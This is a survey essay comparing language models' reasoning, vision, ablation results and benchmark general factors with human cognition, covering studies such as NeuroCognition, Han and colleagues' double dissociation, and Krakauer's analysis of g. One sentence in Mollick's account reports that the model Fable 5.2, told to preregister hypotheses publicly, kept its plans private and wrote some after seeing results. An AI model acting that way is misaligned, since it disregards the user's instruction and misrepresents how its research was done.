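These are four of the ten models, all tested in their July 2026 versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the questions with a hidden requirement but was fourth in selectivity. Problems like the car wash, in which something has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. The models chose correctly in 73% of these when the requirement applied, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds. On average, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

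In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models favoured walking. The preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, in much the same way as when the destination was a coffee shop, whereas a model that based its answer on the need for the car should favour driving at every distance. The need for the car shifted every model towards driving, but six of the seven still recommended walking short distances. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer mainly because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

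People probably find the car-wash question easier than these models do, but the comparison above does not show how much easier. Li and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer, then used the same ratings to calculate the human score. This makes the human score higher than it would be on unfiltered questions.

Prompts meant to fix the problem have had mixed results. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning framework that led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer "drive" in all 100 trials. When the framework was part of a longer prompt, the model answered "drive" in six of 20 trials with one version and in none with another. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Five other answers mentioned it but did not recommend driving.

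A prompt that gets a model to say "drive" when driving is necessary may also make it say "drive" when walking would be fine. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for the goal, it got no better at spotting real requirements and became more likely to act on requirements that weren't there.

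### What a failure says about ability

A person or model may give a wrong answer because they lack an ability or because something prevented them from using it. In a 2020 paper on comparing people with machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should give both the same limits and comparable tasks before judging what either can do. For example, in the nested-sentence tests discussed earlier, after Andrew Lampinen gave language models a few examples, they did well even on sentences more deeply nested than those in the human tests.

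Someone who claims that language models cannot reason logically because content affects their answers may be making the mistake Buckner calls anthropofabulation. By that standard, most people could not reason logically either, because content affects their answers too.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two further forms of anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards to judge models. One is to assume that every failure shows a lack of competence, without considering what else the test required. For example, answering a question about grammar requires more than sensitivity to grammar. They cite a study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank in which language models often seemed better at grammar when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to correct and incorrect sentences than when they asked the models which sentence was better.

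A model may also need more computation than the test allows, or one process inside it may interfere with another. Small networks that have learned a general method of addition can still make mistakes because of answers they memorised earlier. Something similar may happen with syllogisms. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* cites research by Kim and colleagues suggesting that language models have a way of reasoning that does not depend on content, but that their world knowledge interferes with it.

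The other bias is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual method of addition, for example, could still count as competence if it works for new sums, whereas a table of memorised answers would not. Some people may object that humans are the only undisputed example of reasoning in language, and so the only proper standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but think researchers should not require models to resemble humans.

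These allowances could be used to excuse any failure. If a model gets a problem wrong, its defenders can always say that the wording was confusing or that the model needed more time. Millière and Buckner (2024) acknowledge this danger in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, noting that researchers need independent evidence for such explanations but rarely provide it, even when explaining human errors.

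The best reply is that such an excuse can be tested, because if something other than the ability in question caused the failure, removing it should improve performance. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over puzzles in which the solver continues a pattern of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also required counting, which the models were bad at. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code, so that it no longer had to count unaided, and reported that it could then solve the puzzles.

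Step-by-step reasoning affects belief bias and the car-wash question differently. Qwen3-14B lost nearly all its belief bias when it could reason step by step, so it already had most of the ability it needed. But telling four models to think step by step made almost no difference to their selectivity on Li's paired questions. Some of those models already reasoned by default, so the instruction may have added little computation. Still, anyone who thinks the models understand hidden requirements but fail to show it needs another explanation for the failure, and evidence for that explanation.

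People should have to meet the same standard. The slowest people in Lampinen's study still did no better than chance on arbitrary rules, so it is hard to excuse people's poor results on Wason's cards by saying that they answered too quickly.

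## Neuropsychological tests and ablation applied to AI models

Neuropsychologists learn about a patient from scores on standard tests and from the location of the injury. Researchers now study AI models in similar ways, by giving them clinical tests and by ablation, which means switching off parts of a model.

### Boxes, cards and matrices

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three tests for a benchmark called NeuroCognition. The first is the card-sorting test that H.M. took, in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. The second tests spatial working memory. A counter lies in one of eight boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time to find it. The counter then moves to a box that has not held it before, so the player must remember where it has been. The third is Raven's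 matrices, in which the player fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid.

Each test had a picture version and a text version. In the text matrices, for example, each cell held a string of characters, and the strings might grow by two characters from one cell to the next. The researchers tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The human samples were very small: 11 young adults took the box and card tests, and nine took the text matrices.

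A language model has no record of its earlier moves unless they are in the text it receives, so on each turn the researchers showed the models every past move. They tested people both with and without this history. The score on the box test is the share of counters found, multiplied by 1 minus the share of guesses that were avoidable mistakes, such as reopening a box known to be empty. Someone who found every counter in 40 guesses, four of them mistakes, would score 1 × (1 − 4/40), or 0.9.

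People averaged 0.90 without the history and 0.98 with it, and they blamed their mistakes on forgetting. Several models scored close to zero on a harder picture version with 12 boxes and two counters, even though they had the history. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble holding information, while models have trouble using information they have already been given.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. When the researchers added text to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained nothing new. A model that could not use the information should still have had trouble, so GPT-5 was probably failing to read the pictures. To separate the two problems, the researchers treated naming a nonexistent box as a reading failure and reopening an empty box as a failure to keep track. The stronger models made more of the second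 kind of mistake, but a model that misjudges where a box is in a picture may also reopen it by accident. The study also can't show how well models hold information, because it never required them to do so.

On the text versions, the best models equalled or beat the people on all three tests. The nine people got 43% of the text matrices right when choosing from eight answers, compared with a published average of 81% for the picture version. Models generally did better with text than with pictures. When they had to write the missing string instead of choosing it, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56% to 38.5%, while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 60.5%.

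Some models' scores also varied widely between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs, so a single run would have been a poor guide to its ability.

Haznitrama and colleagues also analysed the scores of 156 models on ten ordinary benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, more than the 40% to 60% that g usually explains in people. Among the ten models in the main study, average scores on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on ordinary benchmarks. Scores on the picture matrices correlated with those benchmarks at only 0.09, but with so few models the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

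### Clinical tests of sight

Doctors have tests for patients who see poorly even though their eyes are healthy. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave 51 visual tests, 29 of them clinical, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared the results with published norms or with the scores of 60 people they tested online.

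Clinicians usually count a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a significant impairment. By that rule, GPT-4o and Claude had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests with usable norms, and Gemini had deficits on 16. If scores followed a normal curve, a healthy person would have about one such deficit on average.

The models matched or beat people at naming objects from simple outlines and silhouettes. They did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles, and at identifying shapes that overlapped or were partly hidden. They could name letters and shapes shown separately, but their accuracy fell sharply when these overlapped.

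Tangtartharakul and Storrs conclude that an artificial system can become good at recognising objects without first mastering basic judgements, such as which of two lines is longer. They suggest that captions on the internet usually name the objects in a picture but rarely describe the length or angle of a line.

However, poor scores do not prove that the models failed to register the lines. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite research on other models suggesting that the image-processing part records such relationships but the text-producing part uses them poorly. Warrington and Shallice addressed a similar doubt about K.F. by letting him point to digits instead of saying them. The vision study had no equivalent check. Most of its naming tasks were in the object-recognition group, while many of the basic tests required the models to compare separate images, so some of the apparent deficits may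 reflect trouble with comparison.

The clinical threshold can also exaggerate a deficit on a very easy test, where one or two mistakes may count as an impairment. Some of the tests had only five questions.

All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The newer models in NeuroCognition still did worse with pictures than with text, although Gemini 3 Pro scored perfectly on the easy picture version of the box test and averaged 0.79 on the hard one. Those tests require much more than comparing lines, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the same deficits persist.

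### Whether a human test keeps its meaning

Psychologists regard card sorting as a test of cognitive flexibility, the ability to change approach when the old one stops working. They do so partly because scores are related to other facts about people. For example, people with schizophrenia tend to do worse. A model's score may not have the same meaning.

The models in NeuroCognition did best, relative to people, on card sorting, which tests cognitive flexibility. Yet Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, list cognitive flexibility among the abilities that AI models lack. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write the code for a working chessboard but often set up impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. Claude Code, Anthropic's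 programming tool, had loaded software that could have checked the positions, but did not use it and persisted with an approach that wasn't working.

These results are compatible if the card test measures something narrower in models than in people. In the test, the player learns after every card whether the choice was right, and there are only three or four possible rules. A model building a chess page gets no such guidance and has to think of checking its own work.

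Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether models' scores on their tests predicted performance on other benchmarks meant to require the same abilities. Card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks, and the box test correlated at 0.43 with a test of searching long texts. With ten models, neither correlation was statistically significant. There is little evidence yet that the card and box tests measure the same abilities in models as in people. The picture matrices correlated at 0.87 with another set of visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both.

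### Finding and removing language units

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces thousands of numbers, called units. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units in total.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from brain imaging to look for units that specialise in language. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and selected the 1% of units that most reliably responded more strongly to the sentences than to the non-words. The models normally completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but when the researchers switched off the selected units in Mistral 7B, it mostly repeated the word "fool".

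To test whether losing any 1% of a model's units would cause the same breakdown, AlKhamissi and colleagues also switched off an equal number of randomly chosen units, three times for each model. With random units switched off, Mistral completed the sentence normally. Across ten models, switching off 0.125% of units lowered scores on language tests substantially when they were language units (an effect of 0.8 standard deviations) but very little when they were chosen at random (0.1).

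The researchers used the same approach to look for units that specialise in reasoning, by comparing hard sums with easy ones. For social understanding, they compared stories about people's false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. They found specialised reasoning units in only three models and specialised social units in only four.

The ablation studies also did not show that thought could survive the loss of language in a model. A model without its language units could not understand the questions, so it failed any task given in words. By contrast, Varley's patients with severe aphasia could still do written sums.

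### Formal and functional language ability

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of language ability. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "the keys are" and not "the keys is". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. They argue that language models had become very good at formal competence but remained inconsistent at functional competence. The gap has since narrowed because models have become much better at reasoning.

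The distinction between formal and functional competence comes from studies of people. Mahowald and colleagues suggest defining formal competence as whatever the brain's language network computes. That is a reasonable way to divide human abilities, but a model's abilities might divide differently.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025) investigated this by finding "circuits" for ten tasks in five models. A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activity in the rest of the model with activity from a different example. This test is stricter than ordinary ablation, which can show that a part is necessary for a task but not that it is sufficient.

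The circuits for formal and functional tasks had little in common, as one would expect if the two abilities were separate. But the circuits for different formal tasks also had little in common, so there was no single language network like the brain's. Still, a circuit for one formal task did better at other formal tasks than at functional ones, which suggests some division between the two abilities. Very similar tasks may share more of their circuits. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 features of English grammar in seven models and found that different kinds of grammatical agreement relied on overlapping units.

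### A double dissociation in language models

The clearest double dissociation comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem had a twin with a small change that altered the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron (a unit inside a layer), they estimated its importance to the task:

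importance = (activity on the original − activity on the twin) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if its activity changes between the twin problems and the change affects the answer. The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with that from the twin problem, and measured how much the model's accuracy fell on each of the other 45 tasks. The table gives the average fall.

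| Neurons disrupted | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the language neurons impaired language and left reasoning almost intact, while disrupting the formal reasoning neurons did the opposite. Performance on each kind of task also fell more when its own neurons were damaged than when the others were. This passes Shallice's stricter test for ruling out a single shared resource. After damage to the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. After damage to the physical reasoning neurons, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

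This result is probably compatible with the earlier finding that a model without its language units fails at everything. Most of Han and colleagues' language tasks tested grammar, such as choosing between "man" and "men", whereas the earlier study removed ten times as large a share of units, chosen because they responded to whole sentences. A model can probably lose some control of plurals and still understand a question, so its ability to reason with poor grammar doesn't show that it can reason without language.

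Some of the tasks within a category were also nearly identical, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, which would increase the damage within categories. The categories are not strict modules either, because even tasks of the same kind relied mostly on different neurons. The most important neurons for two such tasks overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

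The earlier *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, five of which could also process images, and found no such separation. Removing the units that responded most to social stories or hard sums harmed performance no more than removing random units. Removing the units selected for mathematics harmed performance on social tasks more than removing the social units did.

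That failure may reflect how they chose the units more than how the models are organised. A unit can respond strongly to hard sums without helping to solve them, just as a car's temperature gauge rises on a steep hill without helping the car to climb. Han and colleagues took account of each neuron's effect on the answer, which probably helped them find a clearer pattern.

Damaging a network does not always produce a double dissociation. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) removed the units of a small network one at a time and compared its mistakes on real and invented words. Most removals affected both kinds of word about equally, and any imbalance was in the same direction, so the study found only a single dissociation.

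### Do damaged models resemble patients?

Several groups have tried to reproduce particular kinds of aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that removing units linked to Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia lowered scores on a clinical aphasia test more than removing random units did. The two kinds of damage had similar effects in an ordinary model. They differed more in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only some of its parts. The Wernicke damage lowered the overall score faster in that model, but greater harm on one overall score is not a double dissociation.

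*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaged models did not reproduce the human patterns of aphasia. This suggests that the symptoms depend on how the human brain is organised rather than on the structure of language itself. If so, a model that writes like a person may still break down in quite different ways.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes a method that does not require damaging a model. Researchers would choose a model known to lack some component, predict which human errors it should and should not share, and compare it with patients. For example, comparing models trained on text with models trained on speech might help test whether reading has two separate routes. But a model differs from a person in many other ways, any of which could cause a mismatch.

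### What exact damage can settle

Ablation avoids several problems that make evidence from patients hard to interpret. Researchers can test a model before the damage, then damage identical copies in different ways. The copies have no time to recover or learn new strategies, and researchers can report every result. Han and colleagues, for example, tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of their 46 tasks.

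Even exact damage can be misleading. Many studies set a unit's activity to zero, and Hanna and colleagues warn that this may put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The model may then fail because the zero disrupts other parts, even if the unit did nothing useful for the task. Replacing the activity with activity from a similar problem reduces this risk. Han and colleagues did this and got similar results when they used zeros or average values instead.

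An effect may also be limited to the task on which researchers found it, so those who test only one task could mistake it for a general impairment. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between words) whose removal made the model's answers resemble those of people with a particular language impairment. It ran separate searches using a task about Cinderella and a task about a sandwich. Of 18 such sets in one analysis, only one produced the intended impairment on both tasks.

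## Whether AI models' abilities rise together

Ablation can separate one ability from another inside a single model. To find out whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, researchers need scores from many models. They then analyse the scores with methods psychologists developed for people, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test.

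### How the analysis works

The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, converts each column to z-scores and correlates every pair of columns. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average model in the table. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks, called the first component, that accounts for the most variation between models. Factor analysis is designed to exclude variation specific to each test, but the two methods usually give similar results.

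If every pair of K benchmarks correlates at r, the first component explains this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The share of variance that the first component explains depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If human tests correlate at 0.45, the first component would explain 50% of the variance in a battery of twelve tests, but 59% in a battery of four. It would still explain 25% if the four tests had no correlation at all.

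*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; final version 2024) was an early study of this kind. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed apparent near copies, which left 591. Scores on their 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and they put the usual human figure at 40% to 50%.

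Some of the difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 or more questions, far more than people can answer before getting tired, so luck had little effect on the scores. The average correlation among the shorter tests alone was 0.63. Nine of the 12 tests also took their questions from the same benchmark, MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects. Three composite scores for knowledge of different subjects correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they hardly counted as separate tests.

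In the 2024 version of their paper, Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor should be called intelligence and used the term "artificial general ability". Psychologists distinguish intelligence, which includes solving unfamiliar problems, from achievement, which is what someone has already learned. Gignac and a colleague had argued elsewhere that language models may show mainly achievement, because a test of intelligence needs new problems and developers train the models on enormous amounts of text. The correlations could not show whether the factor was intelligence or achievement, since pupils' marks in different school subjects measure achievement and also correlate.

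### Did the general factor weaken?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asked whether the general factor had changed as models improved. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, because developers rarely run new tests on old models or old tests on new ones. All 28 correlations he could calculate between eight of the benchmarks were positive, and they averaged 0.82.

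He then divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four tests: MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release date | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
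| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the factor was strongest when every company was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. It then weakened as companies began to specialise and to release reasoning models, which are especially good at hard mathematics and science.

The 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that he could not test it statistically. Even if scores on the four tests were unrelated, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average, because scores from so few models can easily correlate by chance. The last row of the table is therefore very weak evidence that the general factor has declined.

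Krakauer has a better case for an earlier fall. When he added a fifth test, of graduate-level science, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Each period was short, so he argues that the fall must reflect real differences between models and not just general progress over time. But with only seven models per period, a gap this large would appear by chance about two times in five even if the true correlation between two tests had stayed the same. Averaging over ten pairs of tests helps only partly, because all the scores in each period come from the same seven models.

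The models' average score on the five tests also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When tests become too easy, the correlations between their scores can weaken among able models, as they can among able people.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another, but removing the first component itself pushes the remaining correlations below zero on average. With five tests that contribute about equally to that component, they should average about −1/4 even if no model traded one ability for another, and he found an average of −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, though the first of these correlations almost disappeared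 between the second and third periods.

### Larger samples from 2026

In newer data, models' scores on different benchmarks still generally rise together. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed scores on twelve benchmarks, published in July 2026 by Artificial Analysis, an organisation that runs the same tests on every model. Some benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and others test academic knowledge, scientific programming or instruction-following. Among the 96 entries with a score on every benchmark, all the correlations between benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.79. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, compared with 75% in Haznitrama and colleagues' earlier analysis of 156 models.

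Creative tasks follow the same pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. It still explained 76.8% after the researchers accounted for the models' fluid reasoning scores, so the factor reflects more than reasoning ability.

Zhu also tested whether a single general factor captures all the useful information in the scores. He held out each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one general factor or three factors. With the statistical methods that predicted best, three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, or about 4% of the variance in the scores. One factor did better with methods based on decision trees. The scores probably contain only a little information beyond the general factor.

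Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, relies on models' abilities tending to rise together for its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says that one number cannot fully describe a model, since one model may be better at programming and another at understanding images. But the score predicts results on individual benchmarks well.

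In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half of the variance, close to the figure for people. The benchmarks were more varied than in most of the other studies and included video, computer use and a factory-building game. The analysis also had to estimate many missing scores, so its percentage is not strictly comparable with the others. A weaker second component, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that were good at long tasks from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

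### Why the scores correlate so strongly

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so release date can make their scores correlate, much as age does with children's shoe size and vocabulary. If release date explains a share d of the variation in each of two tests, the correlation left after removing its effect is:

remaining correlation = (r − d) / (1 − d)

In the five-test battery Krakauer used, the first component explained 90% of the variation for all periods together, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 between tests. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each test. Taking 60% as typical, the formula for removing the effect of date gives an average correlation of (0.88 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.70. Krakauer found 0.71, with the first component explaining 77% of the remaining variation. So the passage of time inflates the general factor,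 but the factor remains without it. Zhu similarly found that removing the effect of date lowered the main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks had in common from 74.5% to about 60%.

Models also differ greatly in size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for size, and notes that studies of people have no equivalent variable. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size from the scores Kearns analysed lowered their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as in people.

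In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 freely available models and warn that many are modified or merged versions of a few originals. Treating these models as independent overstates how much evidence they provide. Even the 96 entries in the July 2026 data include the same model at different reasoning settings. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same internet text, so they probably acquire many of the same strengths.

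Benchmarks also resemble one another, but this is probably not the main reason that models' scores on them are correlated. Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and a modestly lower 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Finally, developers work to improve their models' scores on the benchmarks that customers and rivals watch, whereas nobody designs children to do well on intelligence tests. Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor, and this work makes them hard to tell apart. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and the scores rise together because developers can afford to do all of it, much as expensive cars have both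 good brakes and good sound systems.

Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Hardy and colleagues also found evidence that training can improve one ability without improving the others. After they controlled for the general factor, models trained to follow instructions did better on a test of following instructions but tended to do worse on a set of reasoning problems that includes murder mysteries. However, the general factor rose reliably with model size, as one would expect if making a model bigger improves something its abilities share.

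A good way to decide between the two explanations would be to test models on something no developer had thought to train for. If those scores also followed the general factor, that would support the deep view. Epoch AI notes that outsiders cannot easily design such a test, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

### How scores can rise together and stay uneven

AI models can be jagged even when the first component explains 79% of the variance in their scores, as the invented scores below illustrate. The first two columns of scores use people as the reference group, and the last two use the four models.

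| Model | Mathematics, against people | Visual puzzles, against people | Mathematics, against the models | Visual puzzles, against the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −5 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| B | 3 | −4 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 4 | −3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Each model is better than the last by the same amount on both tasks. The correlation between the two tasks is therefore 1, and a single component explains all of the variance. But every model is at least two standard deviations above the average person at mathematics and at least two below at visual puzzles. The gap between the two scores is seven standard deviations for all four models, A to D.

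The gap disappears from the last two columns because the researcher subtracted the models' average on each test from their scores. Every model is bad at visual puzzles by human standards, so a model can be average among the four and still far worse than most people. Factor analysis starts from scores like those in the last two columns, so it would give the same result if all four models were ten standard deviations worse at visual puzzles.

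Conversely, scores on two tasks can be uncorrelated across models even when each model has a nearly even profile by human standards. This would happen if ten models all scored within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average person on both tasks, and their tiny differences on one task were unrelated to those on the other.

When models are compared only with one another, their abilities are more even than people's. For two benchmarks with the average correlation in the July 2026 data, 0.79, the gap between a model's z-scores has a standard deviation of about 0.65, compared with about 1.05 for a person's z-scores on two tests that correlate at 0.45. Someone who knows which of two models is better at mathematics can therefore predict which is better at programming with more confidence than they could for two people.

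Knowing that doesn't help predict whether either model programs better than a person. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, beat its predecessor at both mathematics and visual puzzles but still did worse than the average person on the puzzles. Measuring that kind of unevenness requires people's scores on the same tasks, which the factor analyses by Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer and Zhu did not include.

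## Whether uneven AI ability differs in kind from human variation

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, worked either with or without GPT-4, then the best model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports the results, which circulated as a working paper long before a journal published them in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

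About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that involved inventing and promoting a new product. The others had to use figures and interviews to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond GPT-4's abilities. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
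|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks, average quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business problem, correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem, average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Business problem, coherence rating | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The consultants with GPT-4 also completed 12.2% more product tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On the business problem, they finished sooner and wrote more coherent answers, but their answers were more often wrong. The gap between the two groups with GPT-4 could be due to chance, but both did clearly worse than the consultants without it.

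Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of what AI can do jagged because AI may be able to do one task but not another that seems equally hard to a consultant. Their experiment included only one task outside the boundary, chosen for that reason, so the results can't show how common such tasks are. Consultants may also have made some of the errors because they trusted GPT-4 too readily.

### Where the gaps were in late 2026

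GPT-4 is now many generations old. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultant study, described his early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post on One Useful Thing. He judged the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system as good as most experts at most intellectual work that people do on a computer.

Mollick had already used the term "Jagged AGI" for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in an April 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes. But he thought those models were so unreliable that people often needed expertise to tell where to trust them. By November 2026 he thought the remaining gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and were harder to describe.

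He asked Fable, for example, to do original research on entrepreneurship. It chose a question about the fees for registering a company, found data from Colorado and the United Kingdom, and wrote a paper he thought was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model responded to every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also told it to register its hypotheses publicly in advance, but it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

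Mollick also asked the model for a website that would make a famously hard 1941 poetry course enjoyable. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model could fix each fault within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them.

This is one user's account of a few projects, without a comparison to people doing the same work. He also says that nobody had fully checked the research. Still, a supervisor might find the faults he describes in a student's work, and they look much less strange than getting a sum wrong after solving an Olympiad problem.

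### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure how uneven a model is by human standards. They start from z-scores that compare the model with people, and treat any above 3 as 3 and any below −3 as −3. Otherwise, a single task at which machines far surpass people, such as multiplying long numbers, could dominate the result. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these limited scores. It is 0 if the model is equally good or bad at everything by human standards, and reaches its maximum of 3 if half the scores are 3 and half are −3.

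| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores, so Gemini 3 Pro's J is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. The model scored above the human average on both tests. It was less uneven than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

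Morris and colleagues do not calculate how uneven people would be on the same scale, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.5 among people and scores are normally distributed. The gap between a person's z-scores then has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − 0.5)), or 1. About 0.3% of people would have a gap of at least 3, the gap needed to match Gemini 2.5 Pro's index, and about 7% would have a gap of at least 1.82, the gap needed to match Gemini 3 Pro's. The median person would have an index of 0.34. If the tests correlated at only 0.3, about 1% of people would reach the older model's index and 12% the newer one's.

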